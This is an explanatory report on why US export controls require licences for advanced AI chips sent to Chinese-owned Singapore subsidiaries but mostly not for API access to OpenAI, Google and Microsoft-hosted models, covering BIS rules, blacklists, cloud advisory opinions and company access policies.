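# AI model services sold through third-country subsidiaries: the gap between US export controls on chips and on services

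## How AI models are sold and how US export controls work

The United States requires an export licence to ship an advanced AI chip to a Singapore company whose parent is headquartered in China. But the same company ordinarily needs no licence to pay for answers from an AI model that runs on those chips in somebody else's data centre. According to *The Singapore side door*, published by The Next Web, OpenAI and Google confirmed in 2026 that they had sold such access to Singapore subsidiaries of the Chinese technology companies Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, and the sales were legal. This gap exists partly because of how companies sell AI and partly because of what US export law regulates.

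### What a customer can buy

A modern AI model is a file of numbers called weights. Developers produce the weights by running a training program on thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Using the finished model also requires chips, because every answer takes a great deal of arithmetic with the weights. A company that wants AI can therefore buy what it needs at several stages of this process.

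A customer can buy the chips themselves, usually built into servers, and install them in its own data centre. The customer then decides what runs on them, and the seller has few practical ways to see or stop it.

A company can also rent computing power from a cloud provider such as Microsoft, Google or Amazon, which keeps the machines and lets the customer use them over a network. Under infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the customer rents bare machines and installs its own software. Under platform as a service (PaaS), the provider also manages the working environment, so the customer can develop a model without looking after the machines. According to *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a company can train a model either way. Renting therefore gives a customer many of the benefits of owning the machines for as long as the contract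 lasts.

Anyone who has a model's weights can run the model, alter it or pass it on without the developer's help or knowledge. Some developers, including many of the leading Chinese ones, publish their weights for anyone to download. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep the weights of their strongest models private.

Those three companies mostly sell model services, meaning paid access to a model that stays on the seller's or a cloud company's servers. The customer sends in a question, a document or computer code and gets the model's output back. Individuals usually do this in a chat window. Businesses tend to use an API, an interface that lets their own software send requests in very large numbers. In cloud computing, this is called software as a service (SaaS), meaning finished software that the customer uses online. The customer never receives the weights but keeps the outputs, and can use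 them to train its own model to reproduce some of the original's abilities, a technique called distillation.

| What the customer obtains | Who has the chips | Who has the weights | What the customer keeps if the seller ends the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | The customer | The customer, for any model it trains or gets elsewhere | The chips and everything on them |
| Rented computing power | The cloud company | The customer, on the cloud company's machines | Any model or data it has copied out |
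| Model weights | The customer, or a cloud company it rents from | The customer | A working model |
| Model service | The developer or a cloud company | The developer or a cloud company | Outputs it has already received |

Customers can buy a model service directly from its developer or through a cloud company. In a direct sale, the customer signs up with the developer, which sets the terms and decides whom to accept. In a sale through a cloud company, the customer's contract and account are with that company, which offers the model alongside its other products.

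A developer's policy on who may use its models may not bind the cloud companies that resell them. OpenAI did not offer its services in China, and in mid-2024 it announced a crackdown on Chinese developers who were using them covertly. Chinese businesses could still get OpenAI's models through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, which operates in China through a joint venture with a local company, 21Vianet. Three Azure customers in China confirmed this to Liu and Osawa in *OpenAI's China Ban Doesn't Apply to Microsoft's Azure China*. A government that wanted to restrict model services would have to decide whether the developer or the cloud company must check who the customer is.

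### How an export control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, runs US export controls on civilian goods that also have military uses. The State Department has a separate system for weapons. BIS's power comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. As BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets out, the Act authorises the government to regulate exports, keep a list of controlled items and require licences for them. BIS uses that authority through a long set of rules called the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Only Congress can change the Act, but BIS can change the EAR quickly, and the Act lets it do so without asking for public comment first.

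To find out whether it needs a licence, a seller first checks whether its product is "subject to the EAR", meaning within BIS's jurisdiction. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* lists four main categories: all items in the United States; all US-origin items wherever they are; foreign-made goods with more than a set share of controlled American content; and certain foreign goods that are the "direct product" of American technology or software. The last category matters a great deal for AI chips, because factories in Taiwan make most of them. The regulations define an item as a commodity, software or technology, which does not include services.

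Whether a product subject to the EAR needs a licence depends first on how BIS classifies it. The agency maintains the Commerce Control List, on which each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) and a technical description. Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090, and computers that contain them under 4A090. The first digit stands for a field (3 for electronics, 4 for computers) and the letter for a type of item, with A for equipment, D for software and E for technology, but no letter for services. Anything that is subject to the EAR but not on the list is designated EAR99, and sellers can send it to most buyers in most countries without a licence.

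Classification only partly determines whether a chip needs an export licence, because the same chip may need one for some sales and not others. BIS can base a control on four factors, and it usually combines them.

The item is one. A control on 3A090 chips applies to chips above a stated performance and leaves slower ones alone.

Whether a chip needs a licence also depends on its destination. Chips under 3A090 need one to go to China, which is in the EAR's Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. Since 19 November 2026, they have also needed one to go to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States.

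BIS can also base a control on who the user is, whatever country the goods are going to. It can name users on a list or describe a class of users, and the class that matters most for this report is companies with a Chinese parent. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that advanced chips need a licence when the recipient, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau, even if the recipient is somewhere else. This headquarters test covers third-country subsidiaries, which are companies that a Chinese group owns but has incorporated in a place such as Singapore. Such a subsidiary has needed a licence for these chips since 2023, even if it appears on no list. The Next Web's account of the Singapore sales, which describes US export controls as resting on "named entities and named places", is therefore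 too narrow for chips.

Finally, controls can depend on how an item will be used. The EAR restrict a range of items, some quite ordinary, when they are for military use in China and certain other countries. The November 2026 rule added a control of this type for chips that will go into data centres supplying large amounts of computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies.

More than one of these controls can apply to the same sale. BIS warns exporters that a sale that doesn't need a licence under the control list may still need one because of the end use or a special rule for the destination. An advanced chip shipped to Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary currently needs a licence because of its destination and, separately, because of who owns the buyer.

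A seller that needs a licence can apply to BIS, which publishes in advance how it will review each class of application. Under "case-by-case review", the outcome is open. Under a "presumption of denial", the applicant should expect a refusal, so for most commercial purposes the requirement works as a ban. The regulations also contain licence exceptions, which let a seller go ahead without applying if it meets set conditions.

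### Chip controls since October 2022

BIS issued its first broad controls on advanced AI chips for China on 7 October 2022. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the original thresholds in 3A090 with simpler ones, and the headquarters test took effect on 17 November 2023. In January 2025, days before the Biden administration left office, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) set out a worldwide licensing scheme for chips and the first control on model weights, under a new code, 4E091. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce this "AI Diffusion Rule", which left exporters unsure how much of the earlier law contained in the rule still applied. In January 2026 BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for applications to send Nvidia's H200 chip, or others of similar or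 lower performance, to customers located in China. The presumption of denial remained for Chinese-headquartered customers elsewhere, so a Hangzhou company's Singapore subsidiary faced a stricter test than the company itself. The guidance of 31 May 2026 then stated that the headquarters test had been in force all along. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, introduced the data-centre control and the licence requirement for Singapore and the four other countries. It also formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, including 4E091, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes.

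### Two lists that both get called blacklists

News reports on the Singapore sales describe the buyers' parent companies as blacklisted. OODA Loop's headline is *OpenAI and Google sell AI models to blacklisted China groups*, and The Next Web refers to a "US military blacklist". This blacklist comes from a different department than the Entity List and has different effects, though readers who know the term from export control may confuse the two.

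BIS maintains the Entity List, which names foreign companies, research institutes and other parties that officials reasonably believe are involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or pose a significant risk of becoming involved in them. A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, generally decides who goes on the list. For each entry, BIS specifies which items need a licence under the EAR when that party takes part in a transaction, and how it will review applications. The licence requirement can cover even EAR99 goods that the party could otherwise buy freely, and licence exceptions are almost never available.

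Zhipu AI, a Chinese model developer, has been on the Entity List since January 2025. The Standard's *OpenAI says China's Zhipu AI gaining ground amid Beijing's global AI push* describes the listing as barring the company from buying US components. That may be true in practice, but the law still allows suppliers to apply for a licence.

The Pentagon's list is named after section 1260H of the defence authorisation act for 2021, which requires the Secretary of Defense to identify "Chinese military companies" that operate directly or indirectly in the United States. A commercial company qualifies, even if it makes no weapons, if it has ties of ownership, control or affiliation to certain Chinese military, security or other government bodies, or if it contributes to China's defence industry through "military-civil fusion", Beijing's policy of drawing civilian firms and research into military work.

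The stated grounds for listing a company can be thin. The Department of Defense's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) justifies Tencent's listing in one sentence, on the grounds that the company is indirectly affiliated with the People's Liberation Army. Alibaba and Baidu, both added in June 2026, are listed for indirect affiliation with the state body that oversees government-owned companies and for affiliation with the industry ministry. Alibaba has asked a US court to remove it from the list. Zhipu is not on the list.

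Alibaba's place on the 1260H list restricts purchases from the company but does not stop anyone from selling to it. Section 1260H itself "simply requires publication", according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), whereas an older provision on the same subject, in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1999, let the President use emergency economic powers against the companies concerned. *Department of War Updates Section 1260H Chinese Military Companies List* (Kobes, Townsend and colleagues, 2026) describes the consequences that Congress has since attached to listing. Since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon may not sign contracts to buy from listed companies or firms they control, and a year later the ban will extend to other suppliers' products that contain listed companies' goods. Since January 2026 Pentagon contractors have also needed a waiver to use a listed company's AI products in their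 work for the department.

The 1260H list has one indirect effect on exports. Kobes and colleagues explain that a listing is a red flag that the company may be a "military end user" under the EAR, a status with its own licence requirements. The two definitions differ, so a listed company is not necessarily a military end user, but a seller must investigate before providing any item subject to the EAR. Listing also makes it more likely that the Treasury will add the company to a separate list that bars Americans from trading in its securities.

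The term "blacklisted" therefore overstates the effect of both lists, by much more in the case of the 1260H list. It is also misleading about why the companies in the Singapore case face chip restrictions. Their subsidiaries would need a licence for advanced chips even if the Pentagon had never listed the parents, because the headquarters test depends only on where the parents are based.

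## Sales to Singapore subsidiaries and the rules each company set

The Singapore sales became public because the Financial Times asked OpenAI and Google about them in July 2026, for an article headlined *OpenAI and Google sell AI models to blacklisted China groups*. Both companies confirmed that they had been supplying Singapore-based subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. OpenAI also said that it had cut off Alibaba-affiliated users of its API in June. According to OODA Loop, OpenAI disclosed this only after the newspaper contacted it. If the companies had been selling advanced chips, they would have had to apply for licences, so the government would have known in advance.

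### What the two companies confirmed

The confirmation covers less than the headlines suggest. The fullest accounts of the article, Il Sole 24 Ore's *OpenAI and Google are supplying AI to Chinese groups* and The Next Web's, don't include sales volume, revenue, the date sales began or which models were sold. Baidu declined to comment, and Alibaba and Tencent did not answer the newspaper's questions.

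It is unclear whether the subsidiaries were getting the sellers' best models. The Next Web's headline refers to "frontier AI", a term for the most capable models, and InternetUA's *Дочірні структури китайських техгігантів мали доступ до моделей OpenAI та Google* (2026), a Ukrainian account, describes the models as the companies' most powerful. But The Next Web and Il Sole 24 Ore also report that a few of the newest models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6, were under US access restrictions at the time. The subsidiaries may therefore have been buying models less capable than OpenAI's best.

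Some of these sales may also have begun before the Pentagon listed the customers' parent companies, which the word "blacklisted" could obscure. Alibaba and Baidu joined the 1260H list only in June 2026, in an update covered by eWeek's *Pentagon Blacklist Hits China AI Giants Alibaba, Baidu, and Unitree*. That was about a month before the Financial Times article appeared, so sales to their subsidiaries could easily have started before the listing. Tencent had been on the list since January 2025.

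The most important unknown is who used the models. Chinese technology companies have real operations in Singapore. Fortune (2026) describes the city as often the first step abroad for firms of Chinese origin, and reports that Chinese technology giants offer AI researchers with doctorates between $150,000 and $273,000 a year to work there. One businessman with Chinese customers told the magazine that some of their researchers cannot leave China without informing the government, so those companies need a Singapore office with local staff. A subsidiary of this kind might use an American model for its own products and customers. But its engineers could also pass the answers to colleagues in Hangzhou or Shenzhen, or let those colleagues send requests through the Singapore account. The seller cannot tell from the name on the contract where the outputs end up.

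This matters more because the buyers include a competitor. Alibaba develops its own family of models, Qwen, which eWeek reports had recently ranked ahead of models from OpenAI and Google on a coding benchmark. Alibaba could use the outputs of the sellers' models to improve its own products, and each seller has had to decide how to respond.

### The rules OpenAI, Google and Anthropic set

OpenAI does not serve customers in mainland China. Elsewhere it accepts some companies with Chinese owners, but only where it says it can apply safeguards and detect misuse. InternetUA reports that the same policy covers companies with Chinese managers. "We don't think nationality alone should decide access," OpenAI told the Financial Times, according to The Next Web.

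The Alibaba suspension is the best public evidence of how this works in practice. OpenAI detected what it suspected was distillation by Alibaba-affiliated API users, ended their access and reported the matter to the US government. Its monitoring did catch something, and it was prepared to act against a large customer. But such monitoring can only work after the customer has received some outputs, which OpenAI cannot take back. Neither the number of outputs these users collected nor the evidence for OpenAI's suspicion is public. There is no sign in these reports that the reported suspension extended to Baidu or Tencent.

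Google's rule depends more on where the customer is. The company said that its AI services are available in markets including Singapore and Hong Kong, under terms that forbid distillation. It also pointed to "strong protections" (quoted in Combs, 2026, *Google highlights 'strong protections' amid AI sales to Chinese subsidiaries*). None of the accounts mentions a Google rule that excludes customers for having a Chinese parent company.

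Google conceded that geographical restrictions alone won't stop distillation, because sophisticated users can get around them, but this applies mostly to customers who hide where they are. The Singapore subsidiaries were apparently not hiding, since Google could confirm to a journalist that it was supplying them. A seller could turn away openly affiliated companies without solving the harder problem of detecting disguised ones.

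Anthropic does not sell to Singapore subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Before September 2025, its terms excluded customers in China, but Chinese groups could still sign up through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. That month, it extended the exclusion to organisations controlled through ownership from places it does not serve, wherever they operate. This includes any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those places. Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary is therefore ineligible even if it sends no outputs to its parent.

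Anthropic's main reason was that the Chinese government can require companies under its jurisdiction to share data and cooperate with its security services. It was also concerned that Chinese groups could use its models to develop military applications or to train competing models. The change came as the number of subsidiaries in Singapore was growing. These concerns are about what a parent company could be made to do, or could choose to do, with whatever its subsidiary obtains, so they remain even if the subsidiary behaves well. This is why Anthropic and OpenAI can reach opposite decisions about the same customer.

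Anthropic acknowledged to the Financial Times that an ownership rule is hard to enforce, and in early July 2026 it announced new measures against the routes Chinese companies had used to get around its ban. A month earlier, it had told Congress that it believed Alibaba had reached its Claude models through about 25,000 fraudulent accounts. Customers that OpenAI or Google would have accepted openly have a reason to hide their identity from Anthropic.

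All three rules are company policy. US law does not require OpenAI to block mainland China for most of its models, though Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Google Confirm AI Model Sales To Singapore Units* implies that it does by describing US rules as restricting access from China while leaving overseas subsidiaries largely alone. The government had restricted a few of the newest models by mid-2026, but otherwise OpenAI stays out of the mainland market by choice, and another company sells OpenAI's models there. A customer that gets around one of these rules breaks a contract and may lose its account, but that alone does not violate US export controls. The seller can also relax its rule at any time without asking BIS.

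### Microsoft's sales of OpenAI's models

A business that buys OpenAI's models through Azure is Microsoft's customer, so it has to meet Microsoft's conditions, not OpenAI's. To stop a particular company from using its models on Azure, OpenAI has to go through its agreement with Microsoft.

That agreement seems to leave Microsoft a good deal of freedom. OpenAI blocks most Chinese companies, but Microsoft does not apply the same restrictions, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *ByteDance nears $500m Azure deal for OpenAI models, The Information reports* (2026). OpenAI had complained to Microsoft in the preceding months that Chinese firms were distilling its models. These complaints suggest that OpenAI either lacks a contractual right to stop the sales or has one it would rather not use.

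Microsoft's sale of OpenAI's models through Azure weakens OpenAI's case for judging customers by their conduct. OpenAI says it serves Chinese-owned companies where it can watch for misuse, but on Azure, Microsoft deals with the customer and decides whether to suspend it. Closing a customer's account on OpenAI's own API does not close its Azure account. Google doesn't have this problem when it sells its own models through its own cloud.

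In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese creator, had been Microsoft's biggest AI customer in recent years and was on course to spend more than $1 billion a year on its AI and cloud services. Constantin's *ByteDance is Microsoft's biggest AI customer* (2026) says most of the money was going on OpenAI's models. 鞭牛士Bianews' *微软在中国拓展AI业务* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Bloomberg report, lists Tencent, the delivery company Meituan and Alibaba's payments affiliate Ant Group as other buyers of AI models through Azure. Tencent was also reported to be a customer of OpenAI through a Singapore subsidiary.

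Bloomberg also obtained a record of an internal sales meeting in July 2025. Judson Althoff, then Microsoft's chief commercial officer, told staff that revenue from Azure's AI services in China had grown nearly threefold in the year to June 2025, after growth of about 400% the year before. Althoff presented Microsoft as the company that connects the American and Chinese AI industries. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, had told US lawmakers that the whole Chinese market brought in only about 1.5% of the company's revenue in 2024.

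On 18 November 2026 The Information's *Microsoft Nears $500 Million Deal to Sell AI to ByteDance, Irking OpenAI* reported, citing two people with knowledge of the situation, that ByteDance was in advanced talks to spend roughly another $500 million on Azure, mainly to use OpenAI's models. ByteDance builds its own AI, but the article did not accuse it of distilling OpenAI's models, as ChinaTechNews.com points out. A day later the talks had not produced a deal, according to the Chinese business news report *字节跳动拟追加5亿美元微软云服务合同* (界面, 2026).

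That same week, banks paused work on a proposed $480 million loan to Aolani Cloud, a Singapore-based cloud company, for Nvidia chips that ByteDance planned to use, ChinaTechNews.com reports, citing Bloomberg. The pause stalled that plan, but ByteDance's negotiations to buy AI model services for a similar sum were still moving forward.

On the day news of the talks came out, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), called the possible sale "unacceptable" in the committee's press release *Moolenaar: Microsoft Should Not Sell AI to ByteDance* (2026). He objected that ByteDance works closely with the CCP and that Microsoft, which has important Pentagon contracts, should not be "playing both sides" of the AI race. The committee asked Microsoft to brief members of both parties, as CNA's *US lawmakers seek Microsoft briefing on reported AI deal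 talks with ByteDance* (2026) also reported.

Moolenaar said Microsoft should not make the sale, but did not say the law forbids it. The request for a briefing also fits a case in which the committee has no licence application to examine.

The ByteDance case differs from the Singapore sales because a Chinese group that buys from Microsoft may not need a third-country subsidiary. Microsoft already sells OpenAI's models to customers in mainland China, and the reports of the talks do not specify which ByteDance company would sign the contract or where its staff would use the models. A third-country subsidiary is useful mainly for buying from a developer that refuses customers in China but accepts Chinese-owned customers elsewhere.

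### How the rules apply to three customers

The table compares the four sellers' rules, as far as they are known, for an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore, a locally owned company in Hong Kong, and a Singapore start-up whose founders are Chinese citizens. It covers company policy only. None of the three would ordinarily need a US export licence to buy a model service. A supplier would need a licence to ship advanced chips to the Hong Kong company because of its location and to the Alibaba subsidiary because of its parent. Since 19 November 2026, a supplier would also need one to ship them to the start-up, because it is in Singapore and has no American parent, not because of its founders' nationality.

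| Customer | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic | Microsoft, selling OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore | Eligible in principle, but OpenAI suspended Alibaba-affiliated API users in June 2026 | Accepted, under usage policies | Excluded because of its parent | No known bar |
| Locally owned Hong Kong company | Unclear | Accepted, under usage policies | Excluded because of its location | No known bar |
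| Singapore start-up with Chinese founders | Eligible where OpenAI can enforce safeguards | No known bar | Depends on who owns the shares | No known bar |

Reports conflict on whether OpenAI provides access through subsidiaries in Hong Kong. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that both OpenAI and Google do so in places "such as Singapore and Hong Kong", but The Next Web and Free Press Journal attribute the statement about Hong Kong to Google alone. Their version fits better with OpenAI's earlier policy, since Hong Kong was among the places OpenAI did not support when it tightened enforcement in 2024. Anthropic also did not serve Hong Kong when it introduced its ownership rule, so companies based there were already ineligible, whoever owned them.

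"No known bar" in Microsoft's column is an inference. Microsoft sells to large companies in mainland China, so it seems unlikely to reject a Hong Kong company or a Singapore start-up because of its nationality. It may well have other conditions, such as checks on how a customer plans to use the models.

The start-up is the most difficult case for Anthropic. Its majority-ownership test concerns companies headquartered in places it does not serve, not the nationality of the founders. If the founders live in Singapore and hold most of the shares, the start-up would seem eligible. It would not be if a Chinese technology group had bought 60% of it. The result is less obvious if several Chinese venture funds each own a fifth, although a natural reading of the rule is that Anthropic would add their stakes together. Investors can also control a company with less than half of its shares, and the broader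 wording about control gives Anthropic room to refuse such a customer. A start-up's ownership can change with every round of investment, so Anthropic would have to keep checking a customer it had correctly accepted.

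## Why chips are covered and a model's answers are not

The EAR control items, not services. A chip that Nvidia ships to Singapore is an item leaving the United States. When a company in Singapore pays for answers from a model in Virginia, the chips and the weights stay in Virginia and only the answers leave. This is most of the legal explanation for the gap, but not all of it, because some answers are also items and BIS once wrote a control specifically for AI models, then dropped it.

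### What counts as an export

Licence requirements under the EAR apply mainly to exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) defines an export as "an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States", which includes sending or taking an item out in any manner. Carrying a chip to Singapore in a suitcase is an export, and so is emailing chip designs there.

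BIS defines a reexport in the same terms, except that the item goes from one foreign country to another. A dealer who sends an American chip from Malaysia to China reexports it. A transfer (in-country) is a change in an item's end use or end user within one foreign country. If a Malaysian company sells its server room to a competitor, that is a transfer because the servers have a new end user, even if they stay in place.

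The regulations also treat some disclosures as exports. If an engineer in California shows controlled technology to a Chinese colleague at the next desk, this counts as an export to China, which lawyers call a "deemed export". Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release* (2016), technology or source code is "released" when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals it, or when people exchange it in speech or writing. Giving somebody a password that opens a controlled file can require the same authorisation as sending the file.

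The deemed-export rule covers source code, the form in which programmers write a program, but not object code, the form that a computer runs. An American company can therefore let a foreign visitor to its office run a program without making a deemed export, as long as the visitor doesn't learn how the program works.

Each of these definitions requires someone to send an item, hand it over, put it to a new use or reveal it. A customer who uses a model through an API does not receive the weights and cannot read them.

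### Software is covered, but remote use mostly isn't

The US export control list has many entries for software as well as hardware. In December 2024, for example, BIS added controls on software that engineers can use to design advanced chips. BIS also controls many programs that encrypt data. A company that lets foreign customers download such a program is exporting it, even though nothing physical crosses the border.

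The EAR do not clearly cover the use of software that stays on the seller's server. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS has historically found no export when a company hosts software on a US server and people abroad use it over a network. This applies only if those users cannot download the software and do not receive any of its code, a software licence key or controlled technology.

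Chip-design software raises the same question as AI models. A seller needs a licence before a Chinese engineer can install a controlled design program, but it is much less clear whether the seller needs one if the engineer uses the program on the seller's computers. IAPS says a new law on remote access could change how BIS interprets its powers over both design software and AI models.

### Three BIS opinions on cloud computing

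BIS's position on remote use comes largely from three advisory opinions, which are letters answering a question from a particular company or its lawyers. They show how BIS reads its own regulations, but each depends on the facts the requester described, and none is about AI.

The first, BIS (2009), dealt with companies that rented out computing power for storing data or running programs. Customers reached the machines over the internet, mostly with open-source software, and the provider could not see which application a customer was running. BIS told the requester that this service was not subject to the EAR, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

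A provider is still exporting if it sends the customer non-public software to connect to the service, or shares non-public technical knowledge through manuals, instructions or consulting. National Law Review's *Cloud-Based Export Compliance* (2014) warns that cloud companies can bring themselves under the EAR in these ways without noticing.

The requester asked four further questions, and the answers matter for model services as well:

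- **Weapons.** A separate part of the EAR restricts what Americans may do to help others build certain weapons, even if no item changes hands. BIS said that a cloud provider would need a licence if it knew that its service would directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. "Knowledge" here includes being aware of a high probability.
- **Results.** BIS said that the provider is not normally the exporter of data that a foreign customer produces on its machines and takes home. The customer gets the main benefit of that export. But the customer cannot be the "exporter" either, because the regulations reserve that term for somebody in the United States.
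- **Exported computers.** One licence exception allowed companies to export computers on condition that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria could not use them, even remotely. BIS said that the condition still applied if the computer's new owner used it to provide a cloud service. It made an exception for services that draw on many machines at once, where nobody can tell which machine a given person is using.
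- **Nationality.** The provider does not have to ask about the customer's nationality, because the service is not subject to the EAR. BIS added that Treasury sanctions might still require a licence to serve some people or places.

The answer about exported computers shows that BIS could restrict remote use even in 2009, and did so by attaching a condition to an exported machine.

The second opinion, from January 2011, is listed in BIS's *Advisory Opinions* as "Cloud Computing and Deemed Exports". Customers sometimes store controlled technology on a cloud company's servers, where foreign nationals employed as network administrators might see it. BIS said that the cloud company was not making a deemed export to these employees because, as quoted by Export Law Blog, the service provider "is not an 'exporter'".

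The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013) noted that the 2011 opinion left open who the exporter was and what happens when other foreign employees see the data. Nixon Peabody's *The Export Control Implications of Cloud Computing* (2011) observed that the first two opinions covered a limited range of situations and put the burden of compliance on the user, not the provider. Putting the burden on the user is reasonable if the user is an American manufacturer storing its own designs, but much less useful if the user is the foreign company that the government is worried about.

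The third opinion, BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), covers the service most like a model service. It answered a company that wanted customers to use applications in the cloud without downloading them. In the earlier opinions customers rented machines, but here they used the seller's own software. The company asked whether the 2009 reasoning still applied, and whether foreign governments outside a favoured group of countries would need a licence to use some encryption software this way.

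BIS said that the same reasoning applied. The foreign user sends data to the server and gets processed data back, so the software is not exported. Without an export there was "no basis for a license requirement", even for the foreign governments. They could use the program on a server in the United States without a licence, although BIS restricted its export to them.

BIS also said that placing the software on a foreign server is an export that requires permission, but that it is not a reexport when government customers later use the software on that server. DeButts (2014), writing soon afterwards, thought the opinion answered the remaining questions about how companies could sell cloud services abroad without export authorisation.

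BIS had one reservation, that "there may be export of technology in this context". A cloud accounting program would rarely raise this problem, since the customer mostly gets its own figures back. But a language model writes new text, some of which may be technology the customer didn't have before.

### One request from Singapore to Virginia

Suppose an engineer at a Tencent subsidiary in Singapore wants an American model to fix a faulty program. The model runs in a data centre in Virginia.

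The seller opens an account and issues an API key, a long password that identifies the customer. The key doesn't give the engineer a copy of the model or reveal its weights, so it does not release the weights. The seller also provides instructions and perhaps some software for connecting to the service. If these are freely available to everyone, they count as published and the EAR do not cover them. Non-public instructions are technology subject to the EAR, though ordinary ones would rarely need a licence for Singapore.

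The engineer then sends the faulty program to Virginia. This step isn't an export, because the EAR control what leaves the United States. But the copy in Virginia is now subject to the EAR, as all items in the United States are.

Next, the chips in Virginia process the request using the model's weights. This is the valuable part of the service and the part most like using an exported chip. But the chips and weights stay where they are, so there is no export. The engineer does not inspect them, so there is no release either.

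Finally, the model's answer goes to Singapore. If it is a paragraph explaining the mistake, it is probably general information that the EAR do not restrict. But if it is a corrected program, somebody has transmitted software out of the United States, which is an export on a plain reading of the definition.

It usually makes no difference, because most everyday software is classified as EAR99 and can go to Singapore without a licence. Also, under the reasoning of the 2009 opinion, the seller is not the exporter of data a customer produces by using its machines.

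The first reason depends on the customer. For a company on the Entity List, such as Zhipu, the licence requirement can extend to EAR99 items. The seller would then have to rely on the second reason, which is weaker for a model than it was for rented computers. The 2009 opinion concerned customers who ran programs the provider couldn't see. A model developer built the program that produced the answer, and can often read the question and the answer. A lawyer for the developer could still argue that the customer caused the export and benefits from it, but none of the three opinions decides the point.

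The engineer may also forward the corrected program to colleagues in Shenzhen. If the program is subject to the EAR, forwarding it is a reexport, although ordinary software would not usually need a licence for that either. The seller takes no part in the transfer and probably never finds out about it.

### Three harder cases

A model's answer could contain controlled technology. The EAR define "technology" as information necessary for developing, producing or using an item, among other activities. They do not apply to published information, such as textbook material that a model repeats. But if a model worked out an unpublished method for making an advanced chip, sending that method to Singapore would be an export of technology.

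A model's answer might well need a licence if it describes an unpublished method in a controlled category. Morrison Foerster explain that the November 2026 rule's requirement for Singapore covers advanced chips and related software and technology. A customer in Singapore could therefore use a service that needs no licence to ask for something that the seller may not lawfully send without one. The seller would have trouble spotting this because it would have to know that the method was both unpublished and in a controlled category. The more original technical work models do, the less sellers can rely on the exclusion for published information.

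Fine-tuning means giving a finished model extra training for a particular purpose. Many developers offer it as a service. The customer uploads examples, the developer trains a copy of the model on them, and the customer uses that copy through the API. Because the customer never gets the new weights, the law treats this much like an ordinary model service. If the developer instead sends the weights to a customer abroad, it exports an item.

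If a developer copies its model to a data centre in Singapore to give customers there faster answers, it exports the weights, even if it keeps control of the server and shows the weights to nobody. The 2014 opinion suggests that local customers' use of the model through an API is not another export or a reexport. The opinion did not discuss in-country transfers, so one could argue that each new customer is a new end user of the weights. But this would be hard to reconcile with BIS's view that a cloud customer does not receive the software.

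In the second and third cases, the weights are clearly an item that moves. That alone does not determine whether the developer needs a licence, and the licensing requirement has changed since January 2025.

### The rise and removal of ECCN 4E091

In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule added the entry ECCN 4E091, which covered the weights of closed models (those whose developers do not publish the weights) trained with at least 10^26 computational operations. BIS chose this measure because the amount of computing used in training is a reasonable guide to how capable a model is, but it acknowledged that better measures might become available.

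The entry required a licence to send these weights anywhere in the world. BIS would presume denial except for 18 allied countries and territories, which did not include Singapore. The policy was this strict because weights, unlike chips, are easy to copy, so someone who obtains one copy can make as many more as they like. Someone with the weights can also remove a model's safeguards more easily than someone using it through an API.

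BIS did not want to stop American companies from running their models abroad, so a licence exception let companies headquartered in the United States or the listed allies keep model weights in most other countries, including Singapore, if they met security conditions. Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary could not use the exception because its parent is headquartered outside the United States and the listed allies.

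The rule also covered some models trained outside the United States. If a foreign company trained a model on advanced chips subject to the EAR, the weights could also be subject to it. BIS also warned American cloud companies about customers who rented machines to train a model of this size. If the customer's parent company was based outside the allied group, handing over the finished weights could lead to an illegal export, and the cloud company might have helped cause it.

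Several exclusions made 4E091 much narrower than a control on "advanced AI":

- It did not apply to published weights. BIS judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being, and knew of none that had crossed the 10^26 threshold.
- It did not apply to closed models that were less capable than the best published model, since nobody would need to steal them.
- A company could fine-tune a published model and keep the result private without bringing it under the control. The limit on extra training was 2×10^25 operations, or a quarter of a figure based on the best published model, whichever was higher.
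- It did not apply to API access. BIS stated that for user applications and APIs "this rule imposes no new restrictions".

The second exclusion would have freed more closed models from export controls each time someone published a better open model. Because many leading Chinese developers publish their weights, they would have helped decide which American models remained controlled.

The exclusion that matters most for the Singapore sales is the one for APIs. BIS considered model services and chose not to control them because it wanted people around the world to be able to use the best American models while the weights stayed in secure places. Even if the Diffusion Rule had gone fully into force, OpenAI and Google could have sold the same access to the same subsidiaries.

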